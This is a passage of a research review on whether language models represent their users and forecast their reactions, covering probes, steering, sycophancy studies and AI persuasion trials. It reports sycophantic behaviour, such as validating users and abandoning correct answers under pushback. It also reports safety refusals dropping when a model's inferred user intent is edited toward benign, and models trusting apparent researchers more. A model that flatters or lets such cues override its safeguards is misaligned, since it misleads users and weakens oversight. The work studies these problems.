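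An audience test for feedback would have to vary the author and the reader separately. The model could review a poem that carries the poet's name, with the review addressed either to the poet or to a magazine editor who would never show it to her. If the model praised the poem equally in both cases, that would count against the idea that it forecasts her reaction, as it did for factual answers. If the review for the editor were harsher, the result would be harder to interpret, because people write more frankly about a poem to an editor than to its author, and a model could have learned that difference from text alone.

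## Probes and interventions on the model's representation of its user

Researchers with access to a model's weights can test whether it wrote a gentler review for the poet than for an editor because it estimated the poet's feelings. Comparing the two reviews can't show this, but researchers can look for such an estimate in the model's activations, edit it and see whether the reply changes. They have found plenty of information about users in the activations, most of it about the user's present state, such as her age or her wish for comfort. A model that chose its words by predicting their effects would also need an estimate of how she would react to a particular reply.

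### How probes read and steering writes

To train a linear probe, researchers run many labelled texts through a model and record its activations at a chosen layer and position. Each text yields a list of numbers x (5,120 of them in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model) and a label, such as whether the user is a child. The probe has one weight for each number and computes

p = σ(θ · x)

where θ is the list of weights and σ converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts θ until p is high for children and low for everyone else, while the language model itself stays the same. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on texts it hasn't seen.

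High probe accuracy means that the information can be read easily from the activations, but the model may not use it. The information may also be shallow. For example, after a model processes the word "homework", its activations reflect that word, and a probe can use this to predict the user's age even if the model has not inferred it.

Steering tests whether the information affects the output. The direction v that researchers add to the activations is often the probe's own weights:

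x′ = x + N · v

where N sets the strength. If the replies change as though the user were a child, activations along v influence what the model writes. It can still be unclear what v represents, because a direction that tracks childhood may also track short sentences or talk about school.

### The dashboard study

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for representations of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. Real conversations labeled with these attributes were hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 conversations in which the user played, for example, an adolescent or a man.

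They trained two sets of probes. For the reading probes, they added an unfinished chatbot message, such as "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations at its last token. For the control probes, they used the activations at the end of the user's last message, which contain what the model needs for its answer.

The steering test used 30 questions per attribute whose answers might reasonably depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite values such as older adult and adolescent, and GPT-4 judged which reply went with which value. Guessing would be right about half the time. With the control probes' directions, GPT-4 was right for 93–100% of the questions, depending on the attribute. With the reading probes' directions, it was right for only 80–93%, even though those probes identified the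 attributes slightly more accurately. The direction that best predicts an attribute is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects the reply.

Some effects would be hard for a user to notice. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its internal representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available.

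### What the wording alone reveals

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) asked how much of the probes' accuracy the text itself could explain, and trained simple classifiers on the same conversations using only the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. These classifiers used no language model, yet they did about as well as the probes.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording of the whole conversation | Wording of the user's messages | Steering success (control probe) |
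|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 97% |

Garg calls the wording classifier's score a floor, f, and measures what share of the remaining room a probe with score s recovers:

(s − f) / (1 − f)

For gender, the reading probe achieves about a quarter of the possible improvement over the floor, and for education it scores below the floor. These shares are unstable because the floors leave room for an improvement of at most eight percentage points. Comparing the accuracies directly is more informative. Every reading probe's accuracy lies within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. The classifiers also learned some cues from the style of the model playing the user, since their accuracy fell to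 76–90% when Garg trained them on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested them on those written by LLaMa2Chat.

The reanalysis undermines the claim that high probe accuracy shows the model has inferred who the user is. A model told to write as a teenager will use teenage vocabulary, and activations that encoded only the vocabulary would give the same score. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text. But later layers may just collect more information about the wording at the position the probe reads.

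Garg leaves open whether the model represents its user. Testing that would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. The objection also doesn't apply to every probe. Probes that other researchers had trained to detect true statements comparing the size of two numbers were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, where a classifier based on wording did no better than chance.

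The prompt's wording can't explain the steering results, because the researchers got different travel advice from the same prompt by changing the model's activations. But steering doesn't show what the steered direction represents. It may stand for "this user is poor" or for the vocabulary of people who are short of money, and both could lead to cheaper suggestions. Either way, a learned association between signs of poverty and budget advice would be enough to explain the result, without the model estimating whether the user would like the advice.

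### Beliefs inferred from how the model treats a user

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025), Choi, Huang and colleagues at the research group Transluce took their labels from the model's behaviour. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a model that gives the rate for the euro is treating her as French. They call this a "revealed belief". To measure it, they add a follow-up question, such as where to renew a driving licence, and have GPT-4.1-mini judge what the answer presupposes about the user.

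The team wrote system prompts that hinted at one of 80 user attributes and kept the cases in which the model's answers fitted the hint. They then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that receives activations and answers questions about them in ordinary language. It received activations only from the user's question. The system prompt might say that the user exercises a few times a month, while the decoder receives activations from "How many calories should I be eating per day?" The decoder could succeed only if the model had carried the information forward from the system prompt to the question, a stricter requirement than the dashboard probes had to meet.

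Choi and colleagues also tested the decoder on PRISM, a collection of real conversations whose participants had filled in a demographic survey. For Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder identified the user's gender correctly 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder was better at predicting the gender implied by the model's own behaviour, which it matched 73% of the time.

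To steer the model, they adjusted its activations until the decoder gave a different answer. The model's behaviour also changed when the decoder read all layers, but much less reliably when it read only a single middle layer.

More capable models also contain information about their users. In the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic describes a system that converts the activations of Claude models, up to Opus 4.6, into text and back. The text includes traits of the user, such as gender. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues report in *User awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular AI researcher.

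Choi and colleagues expect training on human approval to make models represent their users, since a model with accurate information about its rater can get more reward. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. A person's nationality and exercise habits don't depend on what the model says next.

### Changing inferred intent while the request stays fixed

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, designed a representation for both reading and editing. One frozen copy of a model reads a conversation. A second copy sees only a multiple-choice question about the user, such as whether her intent is benign or adversarial. One linear map, A, compresses the first copy's activations h₁ into 128 numbers, and another, B, writes them into the second copy's activations h₂:

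v = A · h₁

h₂′ = h₂ + B · v

Training adjusts only A and B, until the second copy answers as the model does when given the conversation. The second copy is not given the conversation, so any information it uses about the user must come through v. The 13 attributes include income, political orientation, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, and whether the user wants truth or confirmation.

The team trained the maps on about 50,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing v changed 78% of the model's answers about the target attribute, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the activations and 13% for a random edit of the same size. The edits also changed 37% of the answers about the other attributes, so they weren't very selective.

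Holmov and colleagues then gave Llama a set of harmful requests, and it refused 98% of them. When they shifted the inferred intent from adversarial to benign, it refused 62% of the same requests. Random edits had a much weaker effect, and changing the inferred gender did little more than a random edit. The drop in refusals therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just on disturbing the model.

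This is some of the best evidence that a representation of the user influences an important decision, but the direction for adversarial intent may partly represent how harmful the request is, because a model often has little other evidence of bad intent. Four supposedly different changes also have almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91: from adversarial to benign, from sceptical of AI to trusting, from intolerant of errors to tolerant, and from hostile to conversational. Holmov and colleagues suggest that the model classifies users along this one axis.

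Tolerance of errors is closer to a predicted reaction than anything in the dashboard study, because it concerns how the user would react to a mistake. But it has only one value per user, so it can't show which of two replies she would prefer. The refusals might come from predicting what an adversarial user would do with the answer, but they could also occur without any prediction if training has paired signs of bad intent with refusal.

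The study also casts doubt on the use of artificial cues. The team trained probes on prompts that stated or strongly implied a user attribute before an unrelated task. These probes scored 0.98–0.99 on similar prompts (on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations, where probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.66–0.72. In both cases, the probes were scored against the model's own belief about the user. A model may therefore represent a user differently when the cues are artificial than when they arise in natural conversation.

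### Assumptions about what the user wants

In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied what models infer about what the user wants, which is more closely related to approval than traits such as age are. They suspected that models flatter people partly because the models overestimate how often people want reassurance. They use "assumption" as shorthand and don't claim that models have beliefs in the human sense.

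The researchers first asked models to infer three possible "mental models" of the user behind a message. When a person asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, one of GPT-4o's suggestions was that he knows he may be in the wrong but wants validation. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' assumptions about users whose messages involved personal advice and social conflicts. For the Reddit disputes, it appeared in 28% of GPT-4o's outputs and 27% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For a sample of ordinary chats, the common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

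In a second version, models scored each message from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. Six were expected to increase sycophancy, such as the user wanting validation or emotional support, being right, or knowing more about the situation than the model. The other three, wanting information, practical help or objectivity, were expected to reduce it. The largest models' scores agreed moderately with human annotations, with an average AUC of about 0.72. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen high case scores higher than a randomly chosen low one, so guessing gives 0.5.

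Asking models to first score their assumptions about the user could also make their replies more socially sycophantic than usual. Replies offered more validation when the model had rated the user as seeking emotional support (a correlation of 0.62). This fits the hypothesis, but a message full of distress might independently raise both the rating and the amount of validation.

Cheng and colleagues then trained probes to predict the scores from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, averaged over the user's prompt. In the larger model, the probes explained 64% of the variation in scores on average, and 91% for emotional support. The probes distinguished high scores from low ones with AUCs of 0.81–0.85 in the larger model and 0.72–0.81 in the smaller one. The team calculated these figures within each dataset and then averaged them, so that probes wouldn't do well just by recognising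 which dataset a prompt came from.

Garg's question about wording applies here as well. Most of the scores came from a different model, such as GPT-4o or Gemini, that was given the same prompt. If a probe can predict Gemini's score from Llama's activations, those activations contain enough information from the prompt to derive the score, but Llama may not have derived it itself. The evidence that Llama uses these assumptions therefore comes mainly from steering.

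### What steering the assumptions changed

Cheng and colleagues added each probe's direction to the activations at nine strengths from −4 to +4. A language model then rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing.

Strengthening assumptions such as the user wanting emotional support steadily increased validation, while strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help reduced it. Indirectness increased with the first group of assumptions and didn't change with the second. Acceptance of the user's framing fell slightly with the second group. Many of the correlations exceed 0.89, but they are rank correlations, which measure how consistently sycophancy rose or fell with steering strength, not how much.

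Cheng and colleagues also steered along directions for sycophancy itself. This reduced sycophancy about as well, but a separate model's quality score for the replies dropped by more than half in the worst case, compared with about a tenth when they steered along the assumptions. They interpret this as a sign that the assumptions come between the prompt and the sycophantic reply, but warn that the directions may capture correlated features of language, or that an unidentified factor may be responsible.

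Even if the directions represent what the user wants, the steering results are compatible with all three mechanisms. Strengthening the model's assumption that the proud poet is seeking validation changes the input to all three, and each would then produce a warmer reply.

One result is harder to explain if the model predicts the user's reaction. The team expected that steering towards "the user is seeking objectivity" would reduce sycophancy, but for all but one of the probes it made replies more indirect, with more hedging and vaguer suggestions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective reply is more opinionated and therefore more direct. If so, the steering may produce an impartial style that the model learned to associate with objectivity from its training text. A vague answer would probably annoy a reader who wants an objective one, so a model that predicted her reaction should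 have avoided vagueness. But a model could also expect her to see hedging as balance, so the result is only weak evidence that the model relies on a learned association.

Steering had weaker and less consistent effects on factual sycophancy and on questions about cancer that contained a false premise. Strengthening the assumption that the user knows more than the model lowered Llama-70B's factual accuracy, as would happen if the model gave the user's claims more weight as evidence. Cheng and colleagues note that steering can't supply medical knowledge that a model lacks, and that their automatic scoring of factual answers introduced errors. Still, the contrast fits the pruning experiment, in which removing weights behind factual sycophancy hardly affected social sycophancy.

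### What people expect from an AI and from each other

Cheng and colleagues propose that models overestimate users' wish for reassurance because they learned from conversations between people. To test this, they asked crowd-workers what kind of support a message called for. One group imagined sending the message to an AI system, and the other judged what the sender wanted from another person. For messages written to seek validation implicitly, 94% of answers in the human condition named reassurance or emotional support, compared with 58% in the AI condition. For the Reddit disputes, the figures were 68% and 54%.

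Part of the gap may come from the wording, because the two groups answered slightly different questions. The first said what support they would expect for themselves, while the second said what somebody else was seeking. In another task with more closely matched instructions, annotators inferred the intent behind either a "message" or a "user message to an AI". They again associated the AI version more with information and practical help.

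Models gave the same messages average validation-seeking scores above 0.72, but these scores aren't directly comparable with the share of people who chose an option. Cheng and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of prompts for which a model's scores leaned towards the sycophantic dimensions. That share too was significantly higher than the share of people who expected emotional support from an AI.

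If the explanation is right, models apply a pattern from human conversation to a situation in which people want something else. A learned association could produce this behavior, but so could a preference-based rule with a mistaken estimate of what people prefer.

It is less clear that a model trying to win approval would be making a mistake. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues on imagined and real disputes, people rated replies that took their side higher in quality and said they would be more likely to use the model again. People may expect information from a chatbot and still reward reassurance when they get it. The expectation gap is therefore evidence about what models assume people want, but it can't show whether models predict people's ratings badly.

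### Attention heads that carry the user's opinion

The pruning experiment found weights that support agreement with users, but it did not establish what information those weights handle. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined how three open models with seven to nine billion parameters process a user's stated opinion. They used science questions that a model answered correctly without a stated opinion but got wrong when the user added one, such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

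They compared this prompt with two others that contained no opinion. In one of these, they swapped two answer labels so that the correct answer became B. The model then chose B because it was correct, so the researchers could separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary process of finding an answer.

They copied activations from the prompt without an opinion into each of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

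recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_target) / (Δ_plain − Δ_target)

Here Δ is the model's raw score for the original answer minus its score for the changed one. "Plain" refers to the prompt without an opinion, "target" to the prompt that receives the copied activations, and "patched" to the result of copying them. A recovery of 0 means copying had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference.

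In Llama-3.1-8B, copying activations at the last position of the swapped-label prompt had an effect only from layer 17 onwards, where the model retrieves its answer. When the prompt included the user's opinion, copying had an effect from around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches this position before the model retrieves an answer, and then biases which one it retrieves. A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carries the opinion. Disabling them removed most of the model's agreement with the user and barely affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. In the other two models, the signal was spread over more heads.

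The heads responded to more than a particular answer letter. Eight of the ten most influential heads were the same when questions had no answer options, and when the user objected in a second message. The overlap was also eight when the user described an answer without naming it, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element".

The mechanism differed when users wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without proposing an alternative. Only four of the ten most influential heads were the same, and several of the heads specific to pushback encoded the correct answer the model had just given. Chen, Ying and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer, which lets another take its place.

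The early heads represent which answer the user supports. With bare pushback, the user has already reacted, and the heads involved represent the answer the model is about to abandon. Neither set has been found to encode how she would react to one answer rather than another. But disabling the early heads can't rule out such a prediction later in the network. A model that predicted whether she would approve of B would first need the information that she believes B, and disabling these heads would remove it. The agreement would therefore disappear whether the model treated her opinion as evidence or used it to predict her approval.

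### Has anyone decoded a predicted reaction?

No published study appears to have decoded from a model's activations how a user would react to a particular reply. The studies above were not designed to do this. In the notation used earlier, a predicted reaction P(r | c, y) depends on both the context c and the candidate reply y. The probes for age, intent and validation-seeking produce one value for each context, so their output is the same whether the candidate reply offers praise or a frank assessment.

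Some probes do distinguish between replies. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that compare the activations at the end of two finished replies and identify which one a dataset marks as preferred. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) reports that models contain information about preferences even before fine-tuning. A model could use such information to favour replies that people generally like, but a general preference between two texts isn't a forecast of how one reader will react, and the first paper's probes detect the preference only after the model has processed the whole reply.

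Activations can also contain information about text that the model hasn't written yet. *How Much is Left?* (2026) uses a linear probe to estimate how many tokens remain in a model's reply. The paper avoids the word "plan" because the result doesn't show that the model relies on this information. Similarly, a probe that detected a predicted reader reaction wouldn't show that the prediction affects the reply, unless editing the prediction also changed the reply.

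The closest work on reactions to a given reply studies models' behaviour. In *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) had 11 open models answer a question and then continue the conversation in the user's role. A language model judged whether the invented user message responded to the answer or did something else, such as repeat the original question. Genuine responses were rare when the models always chose the most probable next token. On a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B produced none, but its rate of genuine responses rose to 22% with more random sampling.

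The models may still be able to predict reactions despite these low rates. A correct solution to a school problem gives a user little to respond to, and models normally write as the assistant. Cutting off the end of GLM-4.7's mathematics answers gave the user something to react to and raised the model's rate of reactions from 1% to 55%.

In one example, GLM-4.7 wrote a poem about eucalyptus trees, and the researchers added "What do you think?" to the end. The model then continued as the user, praising the poem but complaining that the request had been for at least 350 words. So a model can produce a reaction specific to its own reply. But the complaint came after the poem was finished. If the model had predicted it while writing, and was choosing its words to please, it would have had a reason to write a longer poem.

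## Persuasion trials with and without information about the reader

In a persuasion trial, researchers ask people their opinions, have a model argue with them, and then ask again. This measures whether their opinions changed after the exchange, which a probe can't do. If the model chooses its arguments by predicting how each person will react, details about the person should improve its predictions and make it more persuasive. Several trials have tested this by giving the model such details for some participants but not others.

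### What knowing the reader is worth

The gain from such details depends on the readers as well as on the model. Let y be a message, d what the persuader knows about a reader, and m(y, d) the average change of opinion that y produces in readers who fit d. A persuader who knows nothing about individual readers does best with the one message that has the highest average effect. A persuader who knows d and predicts reactions perfectly can pick the best message for each kind of reader. The difference is

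gain = E_d[max_y m(y, d)] − max_y E_d[m(y, d)]

where E_d is the average over readers.

In an invented example, half the readers of a message in favour of a congestion charge are drivers and half are cyclists. An argument about journey times moves drivers by 10 points and cyclists by 8, while an argument about clean air moves drivers by 7 and cyclists by 9. A persuader who doesn't know which group a reader belongs to does best by using journey times for everyone, which averages 9 points. A persuader who knows can give each group its better argument and average 9.5, a gain of only half a point. Mixing up the two groups would give an average of 7.5, which is worse than using no information. If clean air moved cyclists by only 7 points, journey times would be the best argument for everyone, and even perfect predictions of readers' reactions would gain nothing.

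### The two best-known trials

Early results conflicted. In 2024, Matz and colleagues found that people rated personalised messages as more persuasive, while Hackenburg and Margetts found no benefit, according to *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026).

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest trials since then, three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for up to ten turns, and rated it again. In the first experiment, the personalised prompts contained the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the later ones, the researchers also trained models on data that included details such as age, education and party. Averaged over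 all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment. The average condition moved opinions by 9.4 points.

The researchers also varied the model's instructions. Telling it to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies that depend more on the reader were less persuasive than the basic instruction. In "moral reframing" the model appeals to the reader's core values, and in "deep canvassing" it draws out the reader's views before arguing.

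Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found an apparently much larger effect in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people in the United States debate one of 30 topics, such as school uniforms, against GPT-4 or another person. In some debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal information, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without it.

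That comparison changes both the opponent and the information it has. Without personal facts, GPT-4's estimated odds were still 21.9% higher than the human debaters', though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Dividing the two odds ratios, 1.812 by 1.219, gives about 1.49, so adding the facts raised the estimated odds by roughly 49%. Salvi and colleagues originally reported this increase as significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), so the trial doesn't establish that personalisation helped GPT-4.

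Other papers have nevertheless cited the 81.2% figure as a measure of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, describes it as the advantage over a persuader without personal data.

### Donation appeals and heart rates

Caffier and colleagues added messages tailored to the wrong person, a control that the earlier trials lacked. In two studies with 658 and 642 people in the United States, each participant read six short posts from cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the other half. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a different profile.

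Personalised posts didn't raise significantly more money than generic ones in the first study. In the second, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. GPT-4.5's posts were the same in both studies, so the difference in results must come from the new readers, the new human-written posts, or chance.

Participants in the second study rated the persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts on a seven-point scale. Personalised posts scored 4.93, generic posts 4.94 and mismatched posts 4.55. GPT-4.5 had clearly used the profiles, since people found posts written for somebody else less persuasive. But they rated posts written for them no more persuasive than generic ones. GPT-4.5 would only need to associate religious readers with religious language to produce this pattern.

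In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 Turbo argued against opinions held by 24 participants, who wore virtual-reality headsets. In half the conversations, the model received the variation in the participant's heart rate and pupil size during each turn. Before participants knew the model was receiving these signals, they rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had them. Across all conversations, participants' opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the model's side when it had the signals.

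These effects are large, but the sample is small and the two conditions differed in more than the signals. When the researchers withheld the signals, they also removed the instructions to infer the participant's state and choose a suitable tone. On average, 68% of the replies contained a question mark when the model had the signals, compared with 92% when it didn't. A more assertive style could have made the model seem more persuasive even if it had misread all the signals. Giving the model another participant's signals, with the same instructions, would test this.

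| Trial | Participants | Persuader | Information about the reader | Effect of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 | 19 models | Opinion and reasons; later also demographics and politics | +0.43 points out of 100 |
| Salvi and colleagues | 900 | GPT-4 | Six demographic and political facts | Odds of greater agreement +48.7%, not significant |
| Caffier and colleagues, study 1 | 658 | GPT-4.5 and human writers | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | No significant gain in donations |
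| Caffier and colleagues, study 2 | 642 | GPT-4.5 and human writers | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | 13.7% of the bonus instead of 11.1% |
| Wei and colleagues | 24 | GPT-4 Turbo | Heart rate and pupil size | +0.57 points out of 7, with added instructions |

### Why the estimates differ

Some of the disagreement may be noise. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, and their interval includes both no effect and a doubling of the odds.

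Even without personal data, a model also gets more information about the reader in some trials than in others. In the UK experiments, participants discussed their opinions for seven turns on average, so a model that started with no information soon had some. The personalised prompts supplied an initial rating and reasons, the kind of information that would come up in conversation anyway. Salvi and colleagues assigned participants a side at random, so what people wrote revealed less about what they believed. GPT-4 was also limited to one or two sentences at each of three stages and had few chances to recover from a badly chosen argument. Personal facts might therefore help more in that format. GPT-4's writing style hardly changed when it had them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that it raised different issues instead.

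A 280-character charity post involves no conversation with the reader, so any tailoring has to be based on the reader's profile. But a profile such as "older, male, right-leaning and religious" is little help in working out why a particular man gives to charity.

### Persuading by the number of claims

In the UK trials, knowing about the reader mattered less than how much information the model supplied. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the checkable factual claims in the conversations. Comparing the different instructions, they found that each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions.

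Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later tested this more directly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared AI systems with human persuaders, including debating champions and professional canvassers, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, and 4.1 points further after the debaters had practised against the AI. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, which cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness closely (R² = 0.89), and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well.

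The restriction changed length and speed along with the number of claims, so it doesn't prove that claims were responsible. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims would persuade. Each might add a little, a long list might look like a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a given reader finds convincing. In the last case, a persuader with many claims has less need to know the reader. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of convincing someone, and knowledge of the reader would double that to 10%. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is

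1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the chance for each claim. With 12 claims, knowing the reader raises it from 46% to 72%. With 37 claims, it rises from 85% to 98%, half as large a gain. This can't be the main reason for the small effect in the 2025 trials, though, because the average conversation there contained only 5.6 claims.

### What persuasive success can and can't show

A message can persuade people even if it was written without information about them. In the 2025 trials, some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations were more persuasive than the fixed message by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5, so the messages achieved about 71% and 66% of the conversations' effect without responding to anything the reader said. The rest might come from adapting to the reader's replies, but a conversation can also include more claims.

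Success in raising money has the same limitation. In the 2026 trials, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded people to give 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional canvassers did. But the researchers had told it to use the same strategy with everyone, explaining what individual donations achieve. The human persuaders also did no better when they reported relying on stories, their partner's values or careful listening instead of facts.

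A large gain from personalisation would be better evidence that a model uses information about its reader, but it would not distinguish between the three mechanisms, because all of them can use such information. The models in these trials were also told to persuade. Salvi and colleagues, for example, told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to convince its opponent, so even proof that it predicted reactions would apply only to a model given that goal.

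A small gain doesn't refute forecasting either. Readers may respond alike, as in the congestion example, or the forecasts may be poor. *HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write the reply that a real person gave to a news video, blog post or similar text, using a profile drawn from the person's earlier writing where one was available. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 9.5 out of 100 for matching the main points of the real replies. Dedicated training raised the score to only 13.2. Predicting a whole comment is harder than predicting whether someone will be persuaded, and the scoring was strict. In a live test, 56% of participants called the trained model's version of their reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own. But a model that used forecasts as weak as Qwen3-8B's would gain little from a profile.

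A more informative trial would change how readers react to the same argument. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) did this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, with 2,144 people in the United States who held a misconception about economic policy. GPT-4.1 tried to correct the misconception over three rounds of conversation. A short message telling participants that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. An experimenter could also show the model this message and check whether it changes its approach, for example by citing sources that the reader's party trusts. If the reason for distrust were less familiar, this would be a revaluation test.

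### Choosing replies by their predicted effect

Some systems are designed to choose replies by their predicted effects. Hackenburg and colleagues built one for the 2025 trials, using best-of-N sampling with a scoring model that predicts persuasion instead of raters' preferences. They trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations to predict how far a participant's opinion would move, given the conversation so far, and used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This fits the formula for consultation almost literally, with change of opinion as the predicted reaction.

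The method added 2.32 points on average for two open Llama models. It raised the small Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, it added nothing in one experiment and 0.80 points in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more similar candidates, so the scoring model has less to choose from.

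The scoring model selected partly for information. The Llama models' conversations contained 1.15 more claims when the scoring model was used. If each claim added the 0.30 points estimated from the different instructions, the extra claims account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The scoring model must then have also used other features, some of which may have concerned the individual reader.

The researchers also tested the scoring model with and without the participant's personal details, and the difference stayed below one point. This system certainly chose its replies by predicted reaction, yet it gained little from those details. A similarly small gain in an ordinary model therefore doesn't rule out that the model predicts reactions.

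*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to whole strategies. Its system plays an operator who must persuade residents to leave before a wildfire arrives. At each turn, a critic trained on past dialogues estimates how likely each of several styles of persuasion is to end in an evacuation, and the system writes its next message in the style with the highest estimate. When people played the residents, the system succeeded 79% of the time, averaged over residents, compared with 74% for a plain language model. It succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations, compared with 42 for the plain model. With simulated residents, the plain model succeeded more often, at 81% compared with 63%.

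### A planner that forecasts the user's next state

The scoring systems output a single number for each option. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner, PUMA, that also forecasts the user's state afterwards. PUMA conducts motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. The client's state is a stage of readiness: not considering change, considering it, or preparing for it.

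When the client sends a message, PUMA updates its estimate of the client's stage, using both the message and its earlier prediction. It then considers several possible actions, such as asking an open question or giving advice. For each action a, it predicts the client's next stage s and next message o, and computes a score:

G(a) = E[H(s | o, a)] + E[−log p_pref(o)]

The first term is the uncertainty about the client's stage that would remain after the client answers. In the second term, p_pref(o) is high for answers that the counsellor hopes to hear, so unwelcome answers add more to the score. PUMA picks the action with the lowest score, and the language model writes a reply that carries it out.

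Suppose p_pref is 0.6 for talk of change and 0.1 for resistance, which gives penalties of 0.51 and 2.30. If an open question would produce each response half the time, its expected penalty is about 1.4. If advice would produce talk of change only 30% of the time, its expected penalty is about 1.8. Adding invented uncertainties of 0.4 after the question and 0.6 after the advice brings the totals to 1.8 and 2.4, so PUMA asks the question.

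Luo and colleagues compared PUMA with other counselling systems built on the same small model, Qwen3-8B, and then removed parts of it.

| System | Simulated clients who reached the preparation stage |
|---|---|
| Basic counsellor | 28.0% |
| Best competing system | 52.0% |
| PUMA without forecasts or scoring of actions | 55.2% |
| PUMA with forecasts but without scoring of actions | 62.1% |
| Full PUMA | 75.9% |

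Forecasting and scoring together account for about 21 of the 48 points that separate PUMA from the basic counsellor. The other 27 remain when PUMA only estimates the client's present stage, so much of its advantage doesn't depend on predicting reactions. The test used only a subset of the data set's 38 client profiles, and every client was simulated.

Simulated people can give misleading results in this kind of test. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) warns that a simulator that leaves out resistance to sales pressure will reward tactics that real customers ignore or punish. Simulation can also underrate a system, as it did with the wildfire system, which lost to the plain model in simulation but slightly outperformed it with people.

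### What ordinary models do without such a design

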